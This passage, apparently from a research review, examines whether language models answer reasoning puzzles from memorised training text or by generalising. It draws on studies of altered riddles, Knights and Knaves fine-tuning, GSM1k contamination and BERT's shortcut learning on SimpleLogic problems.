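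The scores in the two tables also aren't comparable. In the first test, o3 missed 12 of the 97 original puzzles, but in the second it scored 73% on the 64 originals, missing about 17, so the answers or the marking must have changed. In the second test, o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals, so the only evidence that it does worse on easier versions comes from the first test.

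### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) directly measured recall of the original text. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

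Nine models answered each question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the lookalikes. A hundred people, who answered six questions each, got 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the lookalikes. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to lookalikes, the models treated the lookalike as a trick question.

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. They scored the overlap with the real text from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were some riddles that none of them could complete.

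Better recall of a riddle went with a higher score on that riddle and a lower score on its lookalike. When recall, measured by overlap, was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high for the riddle and 0.76 times as high for the lookalike. These opposite effects are hard to explain without memory, because a model that found a topic easy should do better on both versions.

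However, the effect on the lookalikes is modest. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 0.76 would lower a model's accuracy by about 7 points, from 50% to 43%, whereas the average gap between riddles and lookalikes is 34 points. A noisy measure of recall would make the effect look smaller than it is. But models may also have learned a general shortcut, which is to treat anything that reads like a riddle as if it contained a trick. This could cause errors even on lookalikes of riddles that were not in the training data.

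The table compares recall and accuracy for five of the models. The accuracies are estimates that adjust for differences between riddles.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Lookalikes | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 10% |

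Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the riddles, but Gemini did three times as well on the lookalikes. A model can evidently memorise a text without always answering from it, much as a model that fits its training data perfectly can still generalise. The experiment does not show why the two models differ.

All nine models answered without extended reasoning and gave a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore describe quick answers from models available in the first half of 2026, and are a poor guide to newer models reasoning at length. The recall test is also only indirect evidence of what the models saw in training. Experiments that fine-tune a model on Knights and Knaves puzzles until it memorises them avoid this problem.

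These failures may not count as overfitting, because unpuzzles and lookalikes do not come from the training mix. In ordinary text, a passage that begins like the chameleon puzzle nearly always is the chameleon puzzle, so recalling the answer works. Under the three-part split, most of the loss would therefore count as distribution shift, even though the overfitting explanation predicts this dependence on particular training examples.

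### Large swings without a famous original

Accuracy can also change sharply between versions of a problem that is not famous. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a short problem: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

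They tried four pairs of numbers, with 60 attempts at each. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and wrong almost every time when she had four sisters and one brother. Its average of about 48% hides this difference. (The versions also differ in whether they mention brothers or sisters first, so the numbers may not be the only cause.)

GPT-4 had the basic skills. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family but asked how many girls there were in total, a question whose answer is also M + 1. Models that had scored near zero on the main question did well on this one, and the large swings in scores disappeared.

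The version of GPT-4 in this experiment dates from June 2023, almost a year before the researchers published the problem, so it could not have memorised their text. A low score on an altered problem is therefore weak evidence of memorisation without a comparison such as the rewording test. Even that test is less reliable if small changes in wording can change accuracy this much. Malek and colleagues favoured unpuzzles that models failed and reworded versions that a model solved, so random variation alone could produce some of the gain.

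Further training on the Alice problem raised scores without repairing the general weakness. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero. After training on examples built from the same template, it was right nearly every time on most of the number pairs, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it still did badly on a close relative of the problem, in which Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (She has seven, counting Bob.)

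Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same profile, though the researchers had not fine-tuned it. They suspect that the problem had leaked into its training data. This is possible, but the model came out in June 2024, only about a month after the problem was published.

Reasoning models did better but were still uneven. DeepSeek R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but averaged 58.8% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's solutions scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends problem. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder ones, and their scores varied little when the numbers in the problems changed.

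### Whether the model assumes a misprint

A changed puzzle can look like a copying error. Someone who types the chameleon puzzle with 15 instead of 13 may well have made a mistake, and answering the question they meant to ask might be more helpful.

Some of the problems in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) provide the strongest case for this reading. The benchmark has 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. Models were close to perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

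In one of the original puzzles, there is an ant on each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One response included the assumption that the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". This is a sensible reading, because "randomly" has no purpose when clockwise is the only option.

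In terms of probability, a reader should assume a misprint when

p(writer meant the original) × p(this slip) > p(writer meant the variant)

When a famous puzzle appears with one condition changed, a misprint may well be more likely than a deliberate variant, since many people copy out the original and very few would pose the variant. Once the puzzle is given a new story, the writer can't have meant the famous original. The misprint explanation therefore also predicts that models will do better after rewording, so the rewording test cannot distinguish it from answering from memory.

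The written solutions are more informative. In one river-crossing puzzle, four people and their supplies weigh 290 kg, and the boat carries 100 kg. The unpuzzle raises the limit to 300 kg, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that 290 kg was within the limit, but said that they still could not all go at once and answered that they needed five crossings. Its plan doesn't fit the original puzzle either, because one trip carried 170 kg, so the model was not treating the new limit as a misprint.

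Another puzzle asks which of three rooms is safest. The traditional answer is the room with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days, one model still chose the lions' room, falsely claiming that three days without food would leave them dead or extremely weak.

Telling models not to assume a misprint helped only a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prompted five open-weight models not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the puzzle did not state. Scores rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, and the best of the five reached 56.4%. The prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice and check the work, so the improvement may have other causes.

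The small effect counts against misprints as the main explanation for these models' errors, though the models may also have followed the instructions poorly. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the official explanation is that the dog is bald.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that expecting a trick is a reasonable statistical inference when nearly every riddle has one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question at hand requires one. This is a fair criticism of the answers, but it does not show that the models are unable to solve the lookalikes. The human comparison does not settle this either, because the analysis excluded cases where a participant already knew the riddle. In the remaining cases, participants had no original in memory that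 could make them suspect a misprint.

Models can follow unfamiliar rules when the prompt makes clear that the rules are deliberate. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) describes football shoot-outs with altered rules, such as a point for every shot that misses the net. Two reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, named the right winner in every game when given only the rules and the commentary. The accuracy of a weaker model, Gemma 2 27B, fell from 81% under normal scoring to 48% when misses earned the points. These games do not imitate a famous puzzle, so they do not test recall.

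A more direct test would add a sentence to each unpuzzle stating that its wording is correct and deliberately differs from the well-known version. If models had been assuming a misprint, their accuracy should rise to about the level they reach on the reworded versions. If they still gave the old solution, the misprint explanation would be much less plausible.

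## Knights and Knaves puzzles trained until memorised

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on newly generated Knights and Knaves puzzles to control which puzzles the models had seen. The models memorised many of the training puzzles but also got better at puzzles they had never seen.

### How the puzzles work

In Knights and Knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each person makes a statement, and the solver has to work out who is which.

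In one example, Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if I am a knight," which means that they are the same kind. A knight's statement must be true and a knave's must be false, so we can check all four possibilities.

| Oliver | Jacob | Oliver's statement | Jacob's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | True | Impossible: Oliver is a knight but his statement is false |
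| Knight | Knave | True | False | Possible |
| Knave | Knight | False | False | Impossible: Jacob is a knight but his statement is false |
| Knave | Knave | False | True | Impossible: Jacob is a knave but his statement is true |

So Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possibilities. With eight people there are 256, so a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time.

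### The training

Xie and colleagues wrote a program that builds random statements from "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". It keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution and turns them into English with random names. The puzzles involve two to eight people, and most sizes have 1,000 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Two-person puzzles have only 200 for training, because there are few possible combinations. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so a test puzzle has almost no chance of matching one of the 1,000 used in training.

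The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on one puzzle size at a time. Llama3-8B went through its training puzzles 50 times, but GPT-4o-mini went through them only five times to limit the cost. One version of the training used only questions and answers, while the other added worked solutions, which assume a role for one person at a time and go back when they reach a contradiction. An answer counted as correct only if it gave everyone the right role.

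### The memorisation score

Xie and colleagues turned the drop in accuracy after small changes into a score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after a small change)

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9, and the share of solved puzzles it fails after the change is 0.5, so its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The score is the share of all the puzzles that the model solves only in their original form.

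Some changes alter the logic. If Oliver says "Jacob is a knight" instead of "Jacob is a knave", the only solution is that both men are knights, and a model that repeats the old answer gets Jacob wrong. Other changes alter only the language, by reordering the statements, using uncommon names such as Zephyr, or replacing knights and knaves with pairs such as saints and sinners.

A low score can mean that the model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy. Very different models can also get the same score. A model that solves 50 puzzles and still solves five of them after the change scores 0.45, the same as the model above.

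A positive score doesn't prove memorisation either, because a model that reasons unreliably will also fail on some changed puzzles. If it solves each puzzle with probability p, whether or not it has seen the puzzle, and its results on the original and changed versions are independent, its expected score is p × (1 − p), which can reach 0.25 without any memorisation. Scores on unseen puzzles are therefore a useful baseline, and Xie and colleagues found generally higher scores on the training puzzles.

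If a model solves every training puzzle, its score equals its error rate on slightly changed puzzles. When the changes are to the logic, and the changed puzzles are about as hard for the model as new ones, the score is roughly the overfitting gap. Researchers could test whether memory misleads the model by counting how often it gives the old answer to a changed puzzle.

### How much the models memorised

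GPT-4o-mini got nearly all its training puzzles right, and Llama3-8B did the same on the easier puzzle sizes. On the eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, twice what unreliable reasoning alone could produce. These scores were higher for larger puzzles, and GPT-4o-mini generally scored lower than Llama3-8B.

When a puzzle had five or eight people, a model that had solved it was more likely to fail a changed version if the puzzle came from the training set than if it came from the test set. With three people, there was little difference. We would expect this if the models could work out many of the small puzzles but relied more on stored answers for the large ones.

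Changing a puzzle's language hurt performance less than changing its logic. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can solve the same puzzle in different words. But rewording a puzzle leaves its solution unchanged, so a model that recognises the puzzle could still answer from memory.

Accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers swapped the two roles, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied. Llama3-8B's memorisation score on this test was about 0.8. The same people tell the truth as before, but they are now the knaves, so everyone's correct label is reversed. A model will therefore get every person wrong if it repeats the old answer, or if it correctly works out who is telling the truth but still calls those people knights.

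Xie and colleagues suspect the models of a bias towards seeing knights as good characters, and give this test less weight than the others. Knights were also truthful in every training puzzle, so the models never needed the definition to solve them. The models may therefore have failed because they learned a rule that works only on the training distribution, rather than because they memorised particular puzzles.

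### Better results on unseen puzzles

During training, accuracy on the test puzzles and the memorisation score both rose, but the models failed a smaller share of their solved training puzzles when those puzzles were changed. The score can rise while this share falls because the model solves many more puzzles in total. As a made-up example, suppose a model first solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and still solves four of them after they are changed. Later it solves all 100 and still solves 50 after the change. The share it fails after the change has fallen from 80% to 50%, but its memorisation score has risen from 0.16 to 0.50.

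Training on one puzzle size usually helped on the others, with larger gains on puzzles of up to six people. Xie and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, using only the answers. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from about 1%. Training on 10,000 puzzles also raised accuracy to about 90% on puzzles with four or five people. Stored answers cannot explain these results, because the test puzzles were new and some had a different number of people.

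Some of Llama3-8B's improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than logic. Before fine-tuning, it solved almost none of the three-person puzzles, although random guessing would solve 12.5%, so it probably often failed to give a complete answer in the required format. This matters less for GPT-4o-mini, which already solved 42% of the three-person puzzles before fine-tuning.

Two-person puzzles were an exception. After very long training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, Llama3-8B got worse at them, perhaps because it had overfitted to the larger puzzles. GPT-4o-mini also did badly on two-person puzzles after training on worked solutions to eight-person ones. In one case it found the right answer, that both people could be knights, but then kept repeating that there was no contradiction and never reached a conclusion.

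### What the models learned from the answers

Xie and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning inside Llama3-8B by giving it puzzles, each followed by a claim such as "Oliver is a knight". They recorded the model's internal activity for 200 correct and 200 incorrect claims, and fitted a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the fine-tuned models, the classifier was almost perfect at around the 14th or 15th of 32 layers. In the original model, its accuracy was usually below 90%. For puzzles with more people, high accuracy appeared only in later layers, which suggests they need more computation.

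However, they measured the classifier's accuracy on the same examples they had fitted it to. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers, enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 400 examples, whatever their labels. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself. The difference between the fine-tuned and original models is more informative.

In another experiment, the researchers made every training answer wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people in each puzzle, from one to everyone. Llama3-8B still improved on the test puzzles. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that remained correct. But if each number of people was equally likely, an average of 60% of the roles in a five-person puzzle were wrong. Llama3-8B may have learned more about the format than about the logic, although the test prompt already included a solved example that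 showed the format.

GPT-4o-mini did not improve when it was trained on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, and it got worse at puzzles with fewer people. It did improve when no more than half the answers were wrong.

The model also improved when trained on worked solutions that contained errors, as long as the final answers were correct. This held even when every solution included a step from a different puzzle or had its steps in random order. But the model learned more slowly than from correct solutions, and the random order did more harm than the single wrong step.

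### When a model recalls and when it reasons

Xie and colleagues then tested whether they could predict which puzzles a model had memorised. They took the training puzzles that the model solved and labelled each one "reasoning" if the model still solved it after the puzzle was changed, and "memorisation" if not. They trained classifiers to predict the label and measured how often a classifier ranked a random "reasoning" puzzle above a random "memorisation" puzzle. Guessing would give 0.5.

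Classifiers can partly predict which puzzles a model memorises. On three-person puzzles, a classifier using words and lengths scored 0.63 when GPT-4o-mini had been trained on answers alone and 0.79 when it had been trained on worked solutions. For Llama3-8B, a classifier using words and lengths scored 0.63, and one using the model's internal activity scored 0.70. These scores suggest there is some pattern in which puzzles are memorised, but the classifiers capture only part of it. Length was one of the useful clues, and longer puzzles may be harder, so the classifiers may partly be detecting difficulty.

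### An earlier example from arithmetic

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found a similar combination of overfitting and real ability in models already in use. Many developers had tested their models on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems from 2021, and some of its test problems had probably leaked into training data. Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k by having people write 1,205 new problems in the same style.

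To make the two sets equally difficult, they matched the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. People trying to pick out the new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

Some later models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of them, so most of its success did not depend on having seen the problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

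Models that gave the GSM8k test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. But the relationship was only moderate, and one of the models with the largest drops gave the problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed little overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have overfitted indirectly, by collecting similar training problems or choosing the version of a model that scored best on GSM8k.

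### Why memorising and generalising are not alternatives

A model can fit its training data perfectly and have a large overfitting gap, yet still generalise. Suppose training raises its accuracy from zero to 100% on the training puzzles and from zero to 50% on new ones. The overfitting gap has grown from zero to 50 points, but the model has also become much better at new puzzles. Stopping training early to keep the gap small could leave it less accurate on both sets of puzzles.

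A large gap or a high memorisation score is therefore not enough to show that memorising caused a model's failures on new problems. To show that, we would need a similar model that memorises less and does better on new problems. In the Knights and Knaves experiment, accuracy on new puzzles mostly rose with memorisation. This counts against the idea that a model must stop memorising before it can learn a general method. It does not show that memorising helps a model to reason, because accuracy and memorisation both increased with the amount of training.

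### How newer models do

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, a different group, compared several models on these puzzles without fine-tuning them first.

| Model | Two people | Five people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| OpenAI o1 | 83% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 32% | 11% |

The figure for o1 on eight-person puzzles is doubtful, because the model scored 86% in the 2024 experiment. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or different prompts. All four models are now old, and current leading models would probably do better.

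Small models can also do well after training on the puzzles. *Logic-RL* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 67% on eight-person puzzles after reinforcement learning on puzzles with fewer people. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for each new step that a logic-checking program found valid. Their best result on Knights and Knaves was 93.1%.

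Without such training, a small reasoning model can fail on a puzzle with only two people. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) gives an example from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Owen says that Penelope is a knight if and only if she is a knave, and Penelope says that Owen is not a knave. Owen's statement cannot be true, so he is a knave. Penelope's statement is then false, so she is a knave too. The model's output included the point that Penelope could not be both a knight and a knave, but it still treated Owen's statement as true and gave the answer that both were knights.

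Researchers still use the puzzles for training experiments. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses them partly because they are unlikely to appear in a model's original training data. That assumption is safer for newly generated puzzles than for the set that Xie, Huang and colleagues released in 2024, which later models may have seen.

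## Simple propositional logic with every kind of problem in the training data

A model can score almost perfectly on new problems from its training mix and still fail on other problems that the mix could have produced. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found this with BERT, the early language model used in the inoculation experiments. They trained it on several hundred thousand short logic problems. Its accuracy fell, in some cases almost to chance, on problems of the same type generated by a different procedure.

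### How SimpleLogic works

Zhang and colleagues call their set of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about a person called Alice, some rules, and a query such as "Alice is dull?". A rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion, as in "if lonely and hypocritical, then perfect". The model has to decide whether the query follows from the facts and rules. If it doesn't, the correct answer is "false", even when nothing contradicts the query. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answer. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and has at most four times as many rules as adjectives.

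A procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or finds nothing new. One problem has 66 rules and states that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely. The query is whether she is dull.

| Round | Rule | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If lonely, then tame | Alice is tame |
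| 2 | If tame, then friendly | Alice is friendly |
| 3 | If friendly, then dull | Alice is dull |

The answer is "true", and the problem has a depth of three because the shortest proof takes three rounds. For a query that does not follow, the depth is how far a search for a proof has to go before it fails. Every step uses modus ponens, the argument form on which models usually do best, so a rare argument form cannot explain a failure here. The difficulty is finding the right steps among many irrelevant rules.

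### A solution built by hand

Zhang and colleagues chose weights for BERT by hand that solve the task, which shows that BERT does not fail because it is too small. BERT processes text in a series of layers, and with these weights the first layer converts each rule into four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for an adjective and a truth value, which is 1 if forward chaining has reached the adjective and 0 if not. Rules with fewer than three conditions get dummy conditions that are always true.

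Each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. It matches every condition with the conclusions that have the same code and copies their truth values across. The copies are approximate, at least 0.8 for "true" and at most 0.2 for "false". The layer then adds up the three values for each rule to get a sum s, and computes

truth value of conclusion = 10 × [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

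If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any condition is false, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. A model with n layers can therefore solve every SimpleLogic problem that takes at most n − 2 rounds. The standard BERT has 12 layers, and the hand-built version made no errors on problems up to depth 10.

The proof does not show that training would find these weights, or keep them if it started with them. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors. He started with a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and today's language models) whose weights solved a logic task exactly. After ordinary training on examples of that task, the transformer no longer solved it exactly.

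### Two samples from the same set of problems

Choosing at random from all possible problems would give a poor training set, because more than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two methods. Rule-priority sampling first picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random and works out the answer by forward chaining. Label-priority sampling starts from the answers. It arranges the adjectives in levels, marks each one true or false at random, and then adds facts and rules that agree with the marks. According to Zhang and colleagues, both methods cover all of SimpleLogic.

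For each method, they generated 80,000 problems at each depth from zero to six and set some aside for testing. They also trained BERT on a mixture of the two samples and tested it on a third, which they generated with a version of label-priority sampling altered to give statements more alternative proofs.

| Training sample | Test sample | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
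| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-priority | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

Overfitting can explain very little of the error on label-priority problems. At depth 6, the model trained on rule-priority problems got 4.5% of new rule-priority problems and 42.7% of label-priority problems wrong. Under the three-part split, distribution shift accounts for 38.2 points of the label-priority error, and overfitting for at most 4.5.

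The model trained on label-priority problems did worst on rule-priority problems at depth 2 and then improved as the proofs got longer. This suggests that it was not using forward chaining with occasional mistakes, because longer proofs would then have given it more chances to go wrong.

*Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) reports a similar failure with another kind of logic. The models read 15 to 30 sentences, such as "every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter", and judged whether they could all be true together. On sentences of this form, models trained on ordinary random problems spotted 99% of the contradictions with short proofs but only 70% of those with long proofs. Models trained on contradictions with longer proofs spotted 99% of the hardest ones but only 33% of the easy ones.

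Schlegel and colleagues say that the models "overfit" to the settings of the program that generated the problems. In this report's terms, this is distribution shift, because the models did well on new problems generated with the same settings. The second result is also weaker evidence than Zhang's, because the harder training set contained no contradictions with short proofs, and that absence alone could explain why the models missed them.

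### The number of rules as a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT learned shortcuts. The simplest is to predict the answer from the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse, so the answer tends to be "true" more often in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority sample, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

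Negation words predict contradictions in MultiNLI because of how people wrote the sentences, but the link between the number of rules and the answer follows from logic, so it will appear in any sample unless someone deliberately removes it. Its strength still depends on the sampling method, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes when the method changes.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced rule-priority sample. For each number of rules up to 80, about half of its problems had the answer "true". These are the results at depth 6:

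| Training sample | Tested on rule-priority | Tested on balanced rule-priority | Tested on label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced rule-priority | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model did 7.2 points worse on the balanced problems, while the model trained on balanced problems did 2.6 points worse on them. The first model's much larger drop suggests that it was relying on the number of rules. Zhang and colleagues say that only this reliance can explain the drop, which is a little too strong, because the second model's result suggests that the balanced problems are also somewhat harder.

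Balancing also raised accuracy on label-priority problems by 10.8 points. The gap between a model's score on its own kind of problem and on label-priority problems narrowed from 38.2 points to 26.3. The number of rules therefore accounts for just under a third of the gap at this depth.

### Whether such shortcuts can be removed

Other features may explain the rest. More facts make a conclusion more likely to be provable, while rules with more conditions make it less likely, because all the conditions have to hold. Zhang and colleagues measure the second effect with what they call the branching factor:

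branching factor = (facts + total adjectives in the rules) / (facts + rules)

They balanced the data by generating extra problems and throwing many away. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and p is above one half, we can balance them by keeping all the "false" problems and an equal number of "true" ones. This keeps a share 2(1 − p) of the total, so we have to generate 1 / [2(1 − p)] times as many problems as we want to keep. That number rises quickly when several features are combined.

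| Features of the problem | Answer is "true" | Problems to generate for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features together is computationally infeasible. But their figures are for balancing the data by discarding problems, and editing problems takes less computation. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, gave each training problem a near copy with the opposite answer, for example by adding a rule that completed a proof and deleting another rule with the same conclusion. This only doubled the amount of data, and in rule-priority problems it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.

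A low correlation rules out only simple links, and Vompa and Tammet accept that a model could still exploit complicated combinations of features. Zhang's argument therefore holds in a weaker form: researchers can easily remove known shortcuts, but they cannot show that none are left.

Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on rule-priority problems and tested them on label-priority ones. On problems up to depth 6, the edited copies raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 7 points on average, but only if the training also included written-out proofs. Accuracy also depended on the number of layers. With both additions, and with each part of the problem visible to every other part, an eight-layer model answering directly got 62% right at depth 6. Models with 128 layers did about as well when answering directly as when writing out their steps. Zhang's hand-built solution needs only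 eight layers at this depth, although in a wider model, so training seems to produce much less efficient solutions.

### Whether every problem was really covered

The argument that the failure was not caused by problems missing from the training data assumes that both sampling methods can produce every problem. This appears to be wrong for label-priority sampling. In the published procedure, every provable statement that is not a fact gets a rule whose conditions all come from the level directly below it. One counterexample is a problem with the facts A, D and E and only two rules, "if A then B" and "if A and B then C". The procedure can never produce this problem because the only rule for C combines A, which is on the bottom level because it is a fact, with B, which is on a higher level. The model trained on label-priority problems may therefore have failed partly because some structures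 were absent from its training data.

Rule-priority sampling has no such restriction, so the 57.3% score of the model trained on it is better evidence. But even with this method, a positive chance of appearing doesn't guarantee effective coverage. Uniform sampling also gives every problem a positive chance, and Zhang and colleagues rejected it because small problems would almost never appear.

The problems that would expose the shortcut were rare in the rule-priority sample as well. Of 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 had the answer "false". BERT may therefore have learned the wrong rule because it saw too few exceptions to it, which would fit the coverage explanation.

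György and colleagues prove a general result that supports this reply. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers on a share p of problems. If the training sample contains none of those problems, it is the same whichever rule is correct, so no learning method can tell the rules apart. With fewer than 1/(2p) examples, any method will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time when that rule is correct.

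For example, one rule might test whether a number is larger than another, and a second rule whether it is at least as large. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal. With random 20-digit binary numbers, this happens about once in a million pairs, so roughly half a million examples would probably not include a case that distinguishes the rules, even though every pair is equally likely to appear.

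György and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for "exact learning", in which a system gets every well-formed problem right instead of doing well on average. Logical problems have definite answers, and the developers of a general-purpose system cannot know which problems it will have to solve. György and colleagues concede that exactness is very hard to verify, and that current methods might eventually remove enough errors for most practical purposes.

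Their theorem explains how a model can miss rare cases, but BERT got more than 40% of label-priority problems wrong at depth 6. We can't attribute these errors to poor coverage without knowing how rare similar problems were in the rule-priority sample, which neither group measured.

The experiment with mixed training data counts against the coverage explanation. Adding label-priority problems to the training set repaired performance on new label-priority problems, but the improvement did not carry over to the slightly altered sample. If missing examples were the main cause of failure, performance on that sample should have improved at least partly. The altered problems might need their own examples, but if every new failure counts as a new gap in coverage, the explanation no longer predicts anything.

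Training heavily on problems like those in the test may not be the best preparation for it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that models trained only on problems as complex as the test problems failed to learn the task. Models whose training included simple problems did well on the complex ones, even when they had trained on no problems that complex.

### Fine-tuned language models on problems of up to three steps

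BERT dates from 2018, and problems that take six steps and include dozens of rules are hard. In 2025, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues fine-tuned eight newer models on 100,000 problems that took at most three steps, for the paper *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*. The premises were facts or "or" statements, such as "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful", and the models answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on new problems of the same kind and on simplified rule-priority and label-priority problems in the same wording. The table gives accuracy on three-step problems for five of the models.

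| Model | Same kind as training | Rule-priority | Label-priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

In Ariyani and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B did almost as well on the other two samples, although the team writes that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on them. The failure Zhang's group found in BERT is therefore not inevitable, at least on short problems.

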